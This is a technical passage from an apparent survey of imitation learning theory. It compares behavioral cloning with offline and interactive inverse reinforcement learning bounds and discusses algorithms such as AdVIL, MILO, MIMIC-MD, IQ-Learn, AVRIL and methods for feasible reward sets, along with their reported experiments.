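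| Game | What the learner needs | Guarantee on the imitation gap | Gap in the worst example given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward matching | Demonstrations and rollouts | εH | εH |
| Offline Q matching | Demonstrations | εH² | εH² |
| Interactive Q matching | Rollouts and an expert on call | εμH | εH |

The table omits constants, and μ is the recoverability of the problem.

### Where the factors of H come from

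The proof for reward matching uses the function ½ − r, where r is the true reward. The critic can choose this function because r lies between 0 and 1. The function's payoff equals the imitation gap divided by H. No function achieves a payoff above ε, so the gap is at most εH.

The proof for offline Q matching starts from the expert-state form of the performance difference lemma. The learner's value function Qᴸ can be as large as H, so it must be divided by H to fit the critic's range. The payoff of the function ½ − Qᴸ/H is then the gap divided by H², and the gap is at most εH². One factor of H comes from adding up the steps and the other from the range of Qᴸ.

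Interactive Q matching uses the learner-state form, with the expert's value function Qᴱ. A single action changes Qᴱ by at most μ, so dividing by μ is enough, which gives a bound of order εμH.

These bounds hold for every algorithm that reaches an error of ε in the corresponding game, regardless of the number of states. An offline learner can evaluate only the offline Q payoff, so inferring a reward doesn't give it the linear guarantee usually credited to inverse reinforcement learning. That guarantee applies to the variant that needs rollouts.

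### The same policy in two games

Swamy and colleagues use the cliff task to show that the quadratic bound can't be improved. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the learner steps off the edge at the first step with probability 0.01 but otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of reward. On the expert's states, the learner differs from the expert by 0.01 at the first step and not at all afterward. Averaged over 100 steps, the largest difference the critic can detect is 0.0001, so ε = 0.0001 and the bound εH² is 1, equal to the expected loss.

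In the reward-matching game, the critic can also assign a high cost to the bottom of the cliff, where the learner spends the rest of the episode after falling. The probability that the learner has made the mistake is 0.01 at every step, so the critic's best payoff is 0.01. This gives εH = 1, which is again exact.

So the same policy with the same loss has an error 100 times larger in one game than in the other. The comparison between εH and εH² holds ε fixed, although ε measures different things in the two games, so it doesn't show that reward matching loses 100 times less than BC from the same demonstrations on a 100-step task. Rollouts do provide a training signal that includes the consequences of a mistake, and the learner can use it to make serious mistakes less often.

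Using this signal takes more computation. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. In reward matching, the learner must choose a deterministic policy from all complete paths, and with 4 actions and 10 steps there are about a million of them. In offline Q matching, the demonstrations already supply the state at each level, so the learner makes 10 separate choices among 4 actions. A small ε may therefore be much harder to reach in reward matching, even though it has the better bound.

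### Moment recoverability

The earlier definition of recoverability used the true reward, but a learner that doesn't know the reward has to allow for a class of possible rewards. Swamy and colleagues therefore define moment recoverability for an expert together with a class of possible expert value functions. The pair is μ-recoverable if, for every function f in the class, every state s and every action a, f(s, a) differs by less than μ from the average of f over the expert's actions in s. Roughly, μ is the number of steps the expert needs to undo an arbitrary mistake.

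In one of their examples, the goal is to spend time in a particular state, and an expert that always heads there has μ = 1. On the cliff, μ can't be less than H, because even the expert can't climb back up. Interactive Q matching therefore has a guarantee that is linear in H in the first example but only quadratic on the cliff.

A small μ does not improve the offline bound, which contains Qᴸ rather than Qᴱ.

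A large μ is also a problem for methods with rollouts. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some unrecoverable problems, a fixed error rate on individual decisions reduces the total reward by an amount of order H², however the learner was trained. For example, the cliff walker from the first section errs at a rate of 0.001 per step and loses about 4.9 of 100 rewards, so its error in the reward-matching game is about 0.049. To reduce that error to 0.001, its probability of falling would have to be about 0.00002 per step, or about 0.00001 if the episode had 200 steps. Swamy and colleagues conclude that neither rollouts nor an expert the learner can query is a "silver bullet" for such problems.

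### Why BC can still have a linear sample bound

BC is a form of offline Q matching, so the εH² example applies to it. Foster and colleagues prove that with a deterministic expert and shared parameters, BC's gap is at most of order H/n for n demonstrations. The two results are consistent because ε is the error that remains in the game, and its size for a given n can depend on H, so ε can't simply be replaced by 1/n.

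On the cliff, every demonstration passes through the first state. A policy that steps off there with probability p matches all n recorded choices with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a policy with p much larger than 1/n would be unlikely to match the data. The error ε in the offline game is p/H. With p of order 1/n, ε is of order 1/(nH) and εH² is of order H/n.

In the rare-state example from the previous section, the error is of order 1/n, but the loss is only of order H/n, so the εH² bound is too pessimistic. A loss of order H²/n requires a harder problem, such as the tabular one with a separate policy to learn at every step.

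The quadratic bound remains informative when ε comes from incomplete training or from a policy class that lacks the expert, because more demonstrations don't remove those errors. Foster and colleagues also note that their conversion from Hellinger distance to lost return works for any imitation algorithm. An offline Q-matching method would therefore get a linear bound too if someone showed that its trajectories approach the expert's at the same rate. The moment-matching framework can't provide that proof, because it takes ε as given.

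### AdVIL, an offline version of the game

Swamy and colleagues turned offline Q matching into a practical algorithm called AdVIL (Adversarial Value-moment Imitation Learning). One way to derive it starts from reward matching and writes the critic's function as a value minus the expected next value, so that the values cancel as they do in IQ-Learn. After simplification, the loss is

L(π, f) = average over recorded pairs (s, a) of [f(s, a′) − f(s, a)], where a′ is an action drawn from π in state s.

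AdVIL alternates between updating the critic f to increase L and updating the policy to reduce L. In the published settings, the critic learns 100 times faster than the policy so that f stays close to the best response. Since f is a cost, −f acts as a value function.

The derivation doesn't carry the linear guarantee over to the offline setting, because a value function can range up to H even if every reward is at most 1. Restricting the critic to values that imply a reward in the permitted range would require the transitions, which the learner doesn't know.

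Like the simplified IQ-Learn objective, this loss contains no next state, and it can reduce to BC. If f can be any function between −½ and ½ and the expert is deterministic, the critic's best f is ½ for every action the expert would not take and −½ for the action it would take. L then equals the probability that learner and expert disagree, averaged over the expert's states, which is the cruder BC loss from the first section.

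Apart from the effects of optimization, AdVIL can therefore differ from this form of BC only if the critic's class is limited. Swamy and colleagues argue that weighting errors by value is better than treating all action errors equally, as BC does. But the critic can't learn from the demonstrations which errors are harmful, so useful weights have to come from the choice of functions it may use. SPOIL, a newer algorithm by Moulin and colleagues with the same offline payoff, relies on such a restriction.

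The published experiments don't show an advantage over BC. Swamy and colleagues used two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, with 5 to 25 expert trajectories and five training runs per method. They report that AdVIL can match BC and ValueDICE "across most tasks". With 25 trajectories, BC left little room for improvement, scoring 2,083 on HalfCheetah and 2,526 on Ant, compared with the expert's 2,154 and 2,585.

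AdVIL's clearest benefit was that it trained faster than ValueDICE. It needed 50,000 training steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, while ValueDICE was trained for 500,000 on both. Training AdVIL for longer could make the policy collapse, although sudden jumps in the policy loss reportedly give enough warning to stop in time without any rollouts. AdVIL's settings include a squared-error penalty on the policy, presumably a BC term, which would make the tested algorithm partly BC.

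The reward-matching algorithm AdRIL learned a strong policy on HalfCheetah from 5 demonstrations, far fewer than BC needed, but it also used 500,000 steps of interaction with the environment.

### Experts who know more than the learner

BC may do well on these running tasks because the learner observes everything the expert observes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks where the expert has information the learner lacks. Their simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull, but could identify the correct lever after enough pulls.

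One experiment compares two learners that know, for each lever, how the expert would act if that lever were correct. The offline version treats its own earlier pulls as if the expert had made them, so it counts its first pull, which is a guess, as evidence that the lever is correct. In some settings it keeps pulling the same lever for 2,000 steps despite negative feedback, and so succeeds in only one episode out of five. The version that allows for interaction uses only the feedback as evidence, not its own pulls. It matches the expert whenever the feedback carries any information.

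The moment-matching bounds reflect this difference. If the learner's errors fade over a very long episode as it gathers information, its average loss per step also fades under reward matching. The bound for offline Q matching instead adds up all the errors, including the early ones, and in some problems those early errors do keep causing loss later in the episode.

In a version of HalfCheetah where only the expert saw the target speed, BC's performance dropped sharply when it was given the last five steps of history. DAgger showed no such sharp decline. The theory predicts that an offline inverse method would also fail in such cases, but these experiments didn't test one. The prediction is plausible for AdVIL, which, like BC, trains only on histories the expert produced.

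### How small an error the same data allow

The framework doesn't determine how small ε will be for each method given the same demonstrations. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the 2021 bounds assume the learner knows the expert's moments exactly. A learner with n demonstrations can only estimate them, and an algorithm that matches those estimates closely will also match their noise.

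In the tabular setting with a deterministic expert and a separate policy for each step, the bounds on the worst-case gap are of order |S|H²/n for BC and H√(|S|/n) for reward matching with rollouts, where n is the number of demonstrations. With 100 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, the bound is 10 reward units for reward matching and 100 for BC, which is the maximum total reward for an episode. With a million demonstrations, both bounds are 1, and with more than a million, BC has the smaller bound.

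They also construct a problem in which reward matching does worse than BC despite having rollouts. The learner starts in state A or B, takes one action, and spends the rest of the episode in whichever state that action leads to. It then earns 1 per step in A and nothing in B. From A, every action leads to A or B with equal probability. From B, one action does the same, and the other stays in B. The expert never chooses the action that stays in B.

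Suppose 10 percent of episodes start in B, and 55 of 100 demonstrations happen to end there instead of the expected 50. A learner that always stays when it starts in B will end up there in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55 percent of episodes, which matches the demonstrations exactly. It contradicts the recorded actions at the first step but achieves a better match at every later step. Over 100 steps, it loses about 5 of the 49.5 rewards that the expert earns on average. About ten demonstrations start in B, so BC copies the right action there and loses nothing.

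Reward matching has the advantage in a different problem, where the expert's action always leads back to one of many states, chosen at random, and the demonstrations cover only some of those states. In an uncovered state, BC has no data showing which action the expert would take. A learner with rollouts can find out which action leads back to the states in the demonstrations.

Swamy and colleagues propose replay estimation to get the benefits of both. The learner trains a BC policy, runs it in a simulator, and keeps the parts of those runs where it is confident of the expert's action. It uses those parts to smooth the estimated moments, relies on the recorded data elsewhere, and then does reward matching. In the tabular setting, the worst-case gap falls to the smaller of |S|H^(3/2)/n and H√(|S|/n), up to logarithmic factors.

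They tested this on simulated walking and hopping tasks of about 1,000 steps, with at most 20 demonstrations. In one task, replay estimation nearly matched the expert from 12 demonstrations, while ordinary reward matching made little progress. They later tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own method, which reduced but did not eliminate the difference on the noisy tasks. An offline learner can do the BC step but has no simulator in which to replay the result.

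## What transitions from other policies add in theory

Expert demonstrations don't show what follows an action the expert never took, so the learner in the earlier one-dimensional example could not tell whether a correction u turns its deviation x into 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u. One recorded step from almost any other policy would show which formula is right. If a clumsy driver starts at x = 0.1, makes no correction and ends up at 0.11, it is the first, and the learner should steer with u = −1.1x. The driver's skill doesn't matter, because the learner uses the step only to find out how the environment responds.

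To use the information about dynamics in these transitions, the learner also needs to estimate which states are desirable, and that estimate has to come from the demonstrations. Methods that match the expert's occupancy or plan with an inferred reward combine the two, but behavioral cloning (BC) does not, because its loss contains no next state.

### When the learner knows every transition

The most that supplementary data could provide is complete knowledge of the transitions. Rajaraman and colleagues analyzed this limiting case for a finite number |S| of states, a deterministic expert and a separate policy for each time step. With n demonstrations, BC's worst-case gap in that setting is of order |S|H²/n. Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, reduces it to the smaller of |S|H^(3/2)/n and H√(|S|/n), the rate that replay estimation also achieves. It works as follows:

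1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Consider only policies that copy the expert at every combination of state and time step in the first half.
3. In the second half, find the trajectories that pass through a combination missing from the first half. Record how often the expert takes each action in each state from that point on.
4. Among the policies allowed by step 2, choose the one whose own frequencies, computed from the known transitions, come closest to the recorded ones.

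Step 4 is a form of reward matching, because two policies with similar frequencies earn similar returns under any reward between 0 and 1. Step 2 prevents the learner from contradicting a recorded action to improve the match, the mistake that plain reward matching led to in the two-state example of the previous section.

MIMIC-MD has a better rate because it needs to estimate only part of the expert's occupancy. Estimating the whole occupancy at one time step from n trajectories gives an error of order √(|S|/n), or H√(|S|/n) over the episode. But the expert meets a missing combination of state and time step within the first t steps with probability of order |S|t/n at most, and only that share needs estimating. This reduces the error at step t to √(|S|/n) · √(|S|t/n) = |S|√t/n, which sums to |S|H^(3/2)/n over the episode. With 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants,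 the bounds are 10 reward units for BC, 3.2 for matching the whole occupancy and 1 for MIMIC-MD.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time and that no algorithm can improve on H^(3/2) in the worst case when there are at least three states. With two states, the gap is almost linear in H.

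The main example has four states. The learner waits in the first and moves to a junction with probability 1/n at each step. At the junction, a red action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and a blue action leads to a state that gives none. The expert chooses red at some time steps and blue at others, without any pattern. If n is much larger than H, about 37 percent of the time steps have no demonstration that visits the junction. A learner that chose blue at all of those steps could lose reward of order H²/n. A learner with a model of where the actions lead can instead choose red about as often overall as the expert does, so its mistakes in one direction roughly cancel those in the other. The remaining error grows with the square root of the number of missing steps, which gives a total loss of order H^(3/2)/n.

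An expert that takes the blue action gets less reward than it could, but inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert is optimal under the true reward. The 2021 paper shows that this assumption helps when the learner knows the transitions. In the four-state example, it lowers the gap to order H log(nH)/n. In any problem with three states and a reward only at the last step, the gap is of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors, with no further dependence on H. Rajaraman and colleagues contrast this with their earlier result that the same assumption does not improve the worst case when the transitions are unknown. So assuming that the expert pursues some reward, which distinguishes offline IRL from BC, improves these rates only when the learner also has information about the transitions.

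The gain is specific to this setting. When parameters are shared across steps and the expert is deterministic, BC already achieves the linear rate that Foster and colleagues proved, and knowing the transitions cannot improve it. For stochastic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) give no better guarantee when the transitions are known. Knowing the transitions could help much more with continuous actions, because the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found comes from uncertainty about the transitions.

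Text generation is a practical case of known transitions. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the IQ-Learn objective as BC's log loss plus λ times the square of the implied reward, so λ = 0 gives plain BC. Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics and news summaries. The offline inverse method produced slightly better and noticeably more varied answers than maximum likelihood. With a PaLM 2 model, it also did better on mathematics, summarization and translation when sampling at low temperature. The gains were larger with small datasets and long answers, and on the smallest summarization datasets the method avoided overfitting that an entropy bonus did not prevent. But the offline version trains only on the recorded sequences, so it doesn't use the known transitions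 for other tokens. A version that also trained on text it generated gave more varied answers but hardly more accurate ones, which Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute to the model's inability to undo a wrong token. The advantage over BC therefore seems to come more from regularization than from planning. The models tested are also small by current standards.

### A learned model with a penalty for uncertainty

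Nobody can write down the exact transitions of a patient or a walking robot, so the learner has to estimate them from recorded data. Rajaraman and colleagues note that MIMIC-MD can use approximate transitions, with a loss that depends on how inaccurate they are. The estimates will be good where the data are dense and poor elsewhere. Poor estimates are dangerous when a policy is optimized in the estimated model, because if the model wrongly predicts that an untried action leads straight back to the expert's states, the optimization will favor that action.

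Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, address this with an algorithm called MILO (Model-based Imitation Learning from Offline data). The learner has a small set of expert state-action pairs and a large set of transitions from a policy that may be much worse. MILO fits a transition model to the large set and then looks for the policy that minimizes

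the maximum over f of: [average of f(s, a) + b(s, a) along the policy's trajectories in the model] − [average of f(s, a) over the expert's pairs].

Here f is a cost function that a critic chooses from a class F. Without the term b, this would be reward matching with simulated rollouts. The penalty b(s, a) equals H · σ(s, a), where σ is an upper bound on the model's error for the state-action pair, and the factor H accounts for the effect a wrong prediction can have on the cost of all the remaining steps. With finitely many states and actions, σ shrinks with the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the data. In the neural network version, Chang and colleagues train several models from different starting points and use their largest disagreement as the penalty.

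The penalty makes the simulation pessimistic, in that a policy's simulated cost plus its penalty is at least as high as its true cost. The expert's own policy is among the candidates, and the policy MILO selects does at least as well on the penalized objective. The learner's true cost can therefore exceed the expert's only by about the penalty that the expert itself would incur, plus the error from estimating the expert's average cost from a limited number of pairs. With high probability, Chang and colleagues obtain

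imitation gap ≤ 8H² · (average of min(σ, 1) over the pairs the expert visits) + 2H · √(log(2|F|/δ) / (2nₑ)),

where nₑ is the number of expert pairs and |F| the number of candidate cost functions.

The first term depends on the model's error only where the expert goes. The supplementary data therefore need only partial coverage, meaning that C, the largest ratio of how often the expert visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data, must be finite. If the expert spends 2 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, C is at least 20. For continuous problems, where this ratio is often infinite, a weaker condition compares the two distributions along each direction of a feature space.

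The condition doesn't require recordings of mistakes. Expert demonstrations alone satisfy it, with C = 1, but BC can use them too and has the better guarantee in that case. MILO is useful when there are few expert pairs and the large dataset contains the actions the expert would have taken in many other states. The dataset doesn't label those actions as right, but MILO can still find them because, in the model, they lead to the states and actions in the expert's pairs.

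For a fixed dataset of supplementary transitions, the first term can easily dominate because of its H² factor. With H = 100, a thousand candidate cost functions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 expert pairs, the second term is about 4.6 reward units out of 100. The first term falls below 5 only if the average σ is under about 0.00006. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, the formula for σ implies that this would take roughly ten billion recorded visits to each state-action pair the expert uses. This worst-case calculation is not a guide to practice, but it shows that MILO moves the quadratic dependence on H from the scarce expert data to the plentiful supplementary data without removing it.

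Chang and colleagues compare the second term with a bound for BC of order H²√(log|Π|/nₑ), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and conclude that MILO has the better dependence on H. Foster and colleagues later proved a linear rate for BC, which weakens that comparison. The difference between |F| and |Π| holds up better. MILO's bound assumes that the policy class contains the expert, but it does not grow with the size of that class. This is a concrete example of the possibility left open earlier, that an expert with a simple reward and a complicated policy might be easier to imitate through the reward. However, MILO needs a dataset from which the learner can estimate the transitions.

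### How MILO performed

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated tasks in which a figure has to run, walk or hop. For each task, they recorded a million steps from a policy that earned between 25 and 66 percent of the expert's return. They used very little expert data, only 100 state-action pairs for the humanoid. MILO came close to the expert on three tasks. It outperformed ValueDICE and BC on all five, whether BC was trained on the expert pairs alone or on both datasets.

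Chang and colleagues observe that BC can imitate the expert on these tasks from a single complete trajectory, so they made it struggle by using very little expert data, drawn as scattered state-action pairs from a pool of 100 trajectories. MILO also reached expert level on the walker and the humanoid once it had one trajectory's worth of pairs, but BC would presumably do well with that much data too. Training BC on the pooled data is a weak baseline because it copies the worse policy as well as the expert, and the comparison didn't include a BC variant that gives more weight to expert-like transitions. MILO adds a BC loss to its objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the inferred cost.

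The results do support the theory's emphasis on coverage. Chang and colleagues replaced the supplementary data with recordings from weaker policies and measured MILO's return as a share of the expert's:

| Task | Original data | From a policy about half as good | From a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95% | 66% | 42% |
| Walker2d | 72% | 27% | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| Ant | 102% | 99% | 21% |
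| Humanoid | 88% | 72% | 8% |

A policy's return only roughly indicates its coverage, which may be why MILO's performance collapsed on HalfCheetah at a level of data quality that hardly affected it on Ant. Removing the penalty generally made MILO worse and less stable. Later methods such as Offline ML-IRL and CLARE also use learned models and guard against their errors. Their results appear with the other experiments on added data.

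### Which rewards can explain the expert

MILO does not recover a definite reward. Its critic looks for the cost function that gives the largest difference between the learner and the expert, and the last one it finds need not resemble the true cost. Other work examines which reward the data could identify.

Even with unlimited data and known transitions, the answer is never a single function. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate a formula by Ng and Russell (2000) that generates the feasible rewards, those under which the expert is optimal:

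r(s, a) = V(s) − (expected V of the next state) − A(s, a) if the expert never takes a in s, and the same without the last term if it does.

V can be any function of state and time step, and A can be any function that is never negative. As in IQ-Learn, the V terms after the starting state cancel, so each policy's return is V at the starting state minus A for each action the expert would not have taken. The expert takes no such actions, so it is optimal. Each choice of V and A therefore gives another reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly.

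Even with V and A fixed, the demonstrations don't determine the reward of an untried action, because they don't show which state it leads to. Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction and gets home five minutes later. A reward of 1 for every minute at home explains the left turn unless turning right would have been quicker. If no recording contains a right turn, nobody can tell whether this reward is feasible.

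Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, represent this kind of ignorance with two sets of rewards. They consider every transition model that agrees with the recorded data. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all of those models, and the outer set contains the rewards that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them. The reward for being home is only in the outer set, while a reward that also subtracts a large amount for any right turn is in both. Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest bounds on the feasible set that offline data can support, and that the two sets coincide if the data cover every state, action and time step.

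Lazzati and colleagues also changed the definition of a feasible reward. Earlier work required the expert to be optimal from every state, including those it never reaches, which offline data usually can't establish. Their definition requires only that the expert maximize the expected return from the actual starting states. A larger set of rewards qualifies, and the learner doesn't need to know what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

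If the learner has only demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the inner set shrinks to rewards that favor the expert's action regardless of where the alternatives might lead. The simplest example, which Lazzati and colleagues mention, gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other. A learner that maximizes this reward copies the expert in the recorded states and has no guidance in the rest, so it reproduces BC indirectly. A reward that provides useful guidance in unfamiliar states, such as one for being home, typically lies outside the inner set, so the learner has to assume it.

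### How much data the reward takes

The same paper's algorithm, IRLO, uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's actions and a second dataset to estimate the transitions, then computes the two sets from those estimates. It can check a proposed reward in time proportional to H|S|²|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, by calculating the highest and lowest values each action could have under the models that fit the data.

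The number of demonstrations needed depends on how rare the expert's states are, not on the desired accuracy ε, because each state only has to appear in the demonstrations once. If the rarest has a probability of 0.001 at its time step, about 3,000 demonstrations are enough for 95 percent confidence, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of supplementary trajectories needed grows as 1/ε² and, in the worst case, as H⁴.

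With finite data, IRLO can wrongly include a reward in its inner set. A second algorithm, PIRLO, guards against this by considering every transition model within a margin of error around the estimate. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the reward qualifies under all of these models, and includes it in the outer set if it qualifies under at least one. With high probability, the true feasible set lies between the estimated sets even when the data are limited, so any reward in the estimated inner set makes the expert exactly optimal. However, sparse data can leave very little in the inner set, and PIRLO needs more data than IRLO for the same accuracy.

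Zhao and colleagues put the pessimism into the reward itself. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), uses estimated transitions in the formula above and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarely recorded actions. Unlike the supplementary data discussed so far, their data include an expert label for each state the other policy visits. The label is either the action the expert would take there or a yes or no on whether the expert might take the recorded action. To use RLP, a hospital with thousands of routine cases would need a specialist to review every decision in them.

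Up to logarithmic factors, RLP needs on the order of H⁴|S|C log 𝒩/ε² episodes for small ε. C is a coverage ratio similar to MILO's, averaged over pairs, and log 𝒩, which is at most of order |S|, measures how many choices of V the learner is meant to cover. Without the log 𝒩 factor, the count resembles the known count for offline reinforcement learning with a given reward, and in this sense Zhao and colleagues call IRL no harder than standard reinforcement learning. They also prove a lower bound that matches in |S|, C and ε when there are at least as many actions as states, though the two bounds still differ by a factor of H².

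Lazzati and colleagues object that RLP keeps the older definition of feasibility. They also argue that, under partial coverage, RLP's rewards are safe to use only if the policy that produced the data is close enough to the expert's.

### A good explanation and a good policy

A reward is feasible if the expert is optimal under it. Learning a feasible reward doesn't guarantee a policy as good as the expert's, because other policies can also be optimal under that reward and do badly under the true one. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal.

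Zhao and colleagues give two conditions under which planning with an estimated reward works. The estimate must not exceed the true reward for any action, and it must be within ε of the true reward, on average, along the trajectories of some policy that is nearly optimal under the true reward. If both hold and that policy is exactly optimal, an optimal plan for the estimate loses at most ε. The first condition serves the same purpose as MILO's penalty, since overrating a single untried action could lead the learner to choose it. But the "true reward" here is whichever feasible reward the learner set out to estimate, and the result doesn't identify which V and A correspond to the reward that will decide the learner's return.

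RLP also has a guarantee when the only data are full expert trajectories, and this guarantee requires on the order of H³|S| log 𝒩/ε² episodes for small ε. Every untried action then receives the largest possible penalty, so a planner will tend to avoid untried actions wherever the expert's action is known. It therefore follows the expert because of the penalty rather than any evidence about the consequences of other actions.

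With 100 states, 100 steps and a tolerance of one reward unit, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee for BC requires about a million demonstrations and the one for RLP about ten billion. These are upper bounds for different tasks, and RLP's covers all feasible rewards at once, which is far more than imitation requires. The extra demonstrations make more sense if someone wants to understand the expert's aims or use the reward in a different environment. Zhao and colleagues prove separate guarantees for the second case. Neither use of the reward closes the imitation gap in the environment where the expert acted.

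Zhao and colleagues' planning result also assumes that the learner plans with the true transitions. An offline learner has to plan in a model estimated from the same limited data. Even with a well-chosen reward, the model must accurately predict the consequences of the actions the plan relies on, or the plan must avoid those actions. MILO's penalty addresses this problem.

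## Experiments with expert demonstrations alone

The worst-case theory doesn't show how often an inverse method beats behavioral cloning (BC) on ordinary tasks when both have only expert demonstrations. Most published comparisons use three small control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm above a given height) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). Each has two to four possible actions. The experimenters train an expert on the true reward and record its behavior. They hide the reward from the imitation methods, then run the learned policies in the simulator to score them.

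### IQ-Learn without rollouts

IQ-Learn, introduced in the first section, searches over Q functions, each of which implies a reward. Its full objective includes the average of V at the start of an episode. Garg and colleagues found that estimating this average from recorded starting states led to overfitting. They replaced it with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over all recorded steps, which has the same expected value. Most of the remaining terms then cancel too, and the offline version minimizes

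average of [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + (1/4α) · average of [Q(s, a) − γV(s′)]².

Both averages run over the recorded steps, V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, b) over all actions b, and α controls the strength of the second term. The first term equals −log π(a | s), which is BC's log loss, and the second is the squared implied reward. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore BC with a penalty, the same form that Wulfmeier and colleagues used for language models.

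Adding 10 to the Q of every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the log loss does not determine the overall level of Q in each state. The penalty determines that level by linking each state to the next, and it is the only term in the objective that uses the next state.

But with an unrestricted Q function and a deterministic expert, the penalty does not change the learned policy. If, in every recorded state, Q is 0 for the expert's action and very low for every other action, then V is almost 0 and both terms are close to their minimum of zero. The objective can only get that low if the policy copies every recorded action, and the objective does not constrain states outside the data. Any advantage over BC must come from how the penalty changes the way a neural network generalizes, or from stopping training before the minimum.

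Garg and colleagues tested the offline version on the three control problems with 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrations. They repeated each run with 10 random seeds and scored every policy over 300 episodes. They published the offline returns only as curves and reported that IQ-Learn "strongly outperforms" BC and the other methods. With one demonstration, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

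The same paper reports larger margins over BC, but in experiments that weren't offline, because IQ-Learn could also interact with the environment. On a simulated humanoid with 10 demonstrations, for example, IQ-Learn scored 5,288 and BC scored 2,057.

This also applies to their illustration of why dynamics matter, a 100-step problem in which the single recorded trajectory never visits one of the states. A learner that copies the expert's first action ends up in that state half of the time, and has to know which action leads back. BC earned about 54 of the 100 available rewards and IQ-Learn earned all 100, but the online version of IQ-Learn was used, which, unlike an offline learner, could visit the missing state and try its actions.

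One experiment tests the role of the next state offline. On CartPole with one demonstration, Garg and colleagues set γ to 0, which removes the next state from the objective. Returns fell sharply as training went on, whereas training with γ = 0.99 was stable. This suggests that the link between successive states helps, but the γ = 0 run isn't BC, because it keeps the penalty, which pulls the Q-values of the expert's own actions toward zero.

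### AVRIL

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts from a prior distribution over the unknown reward and gives more weight to rewards under which the recorded actions are likely, assuming that the expert usually prefers actions with a higher Q. But each candidate reward needs its own Q function, and computing one means solving a reinforcement learning problem. According to Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, older methods would have to do this thousands of times.

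Their alternative, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), trains two networks at once. The first outputs a normal distribution q over the reward, and the second outputs Q, from which the policy follows as π(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)). The parameter β expresses how reliably the expert picks the best action. AVRIL maximizes the sum over recorded steps of

log π(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

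where KL measures how far q has moved from the prior and a′ is the recorded next action. The last term rewards agreement between the networks: the reward implied by Q should be likely under q.

The first term is again BC's log-likelihood. Chan and van der Schaar describe AVRIL as a policy-learning method regularized by a consistency requirement. They also show that if the two networks agree on average and the prior is a standard normal distribution, the KL term contains half the square of the implied reward. AVRIL then has nearly the same penalty as IQ-Learn, plus a term for the variance of the reward.

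Chan and van der Schaar used the same three tasks, the same numbers of demonstrations, 10 repetitions and 300 test episodes. AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level on all three tasks, though it sometimes needed more demonstrations than methods designed purely for offline imitation. They claim only competitive performance, because their main aim was to learn about the reward. In a small grid world, the learned reward was most uncertain in places the expert seldom visited. AVRIL can therefore flag states where its reward estimate is uncertain, but this doesn't give it a better action in those states.

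*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newer Bayesian method, similarly reports results competitive with state-of-the-art imitation methods. It keeps a distribution over both rewards and optimal Q-values, and its uncertainty estimates are useful for deciding which demonstrations to request next. This is a different benefit from closing the imitation gap with a fixed dataset. Moulin and colleagues, however, report that their algorithm SPOIL outperforms BC.

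### A reward read off a cloned policy

Coherent soft imitation learning (Watson and colleagues, 2023) reverses the usual order. It trains a BC policy first and then reads a reward off it. In its simplest form, the reward is

r(s, a) = log π_BC(a | s),

so an action that the BC policy considers unlikely has a very negative reward.

The BC policy is already optimal for this reward with the usual entropy bonus. Suppose every state has a value of 0. Then Q(s, a) equals the reward, log π_BC(a | s), and the soft-optimal policy, which is proportional to exp Q, is π_BC itself. Its probabilities sum to 1, so V = log 1 = 0, consistent with the assumption. An exact optimizer would therefore return the BC policy it started from, whatever the transitions are.

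To improve on BC, the learner has to change part of this setup. If it reduces the bonus for randomness, for example, the best policy no longer just copies but also steers toward states where the BC policy is confident. This would be useful if the BC policy became less confident away from the demonstrations, because the reward would then draw the learner back toward them. But a neural network can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar states, so the design of the BC policy matters a great deal. Steering also requires knowing where actions lead, and the learner has little information about that without rollouts or supplementary data.

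### An older penalty and an explicit reward search

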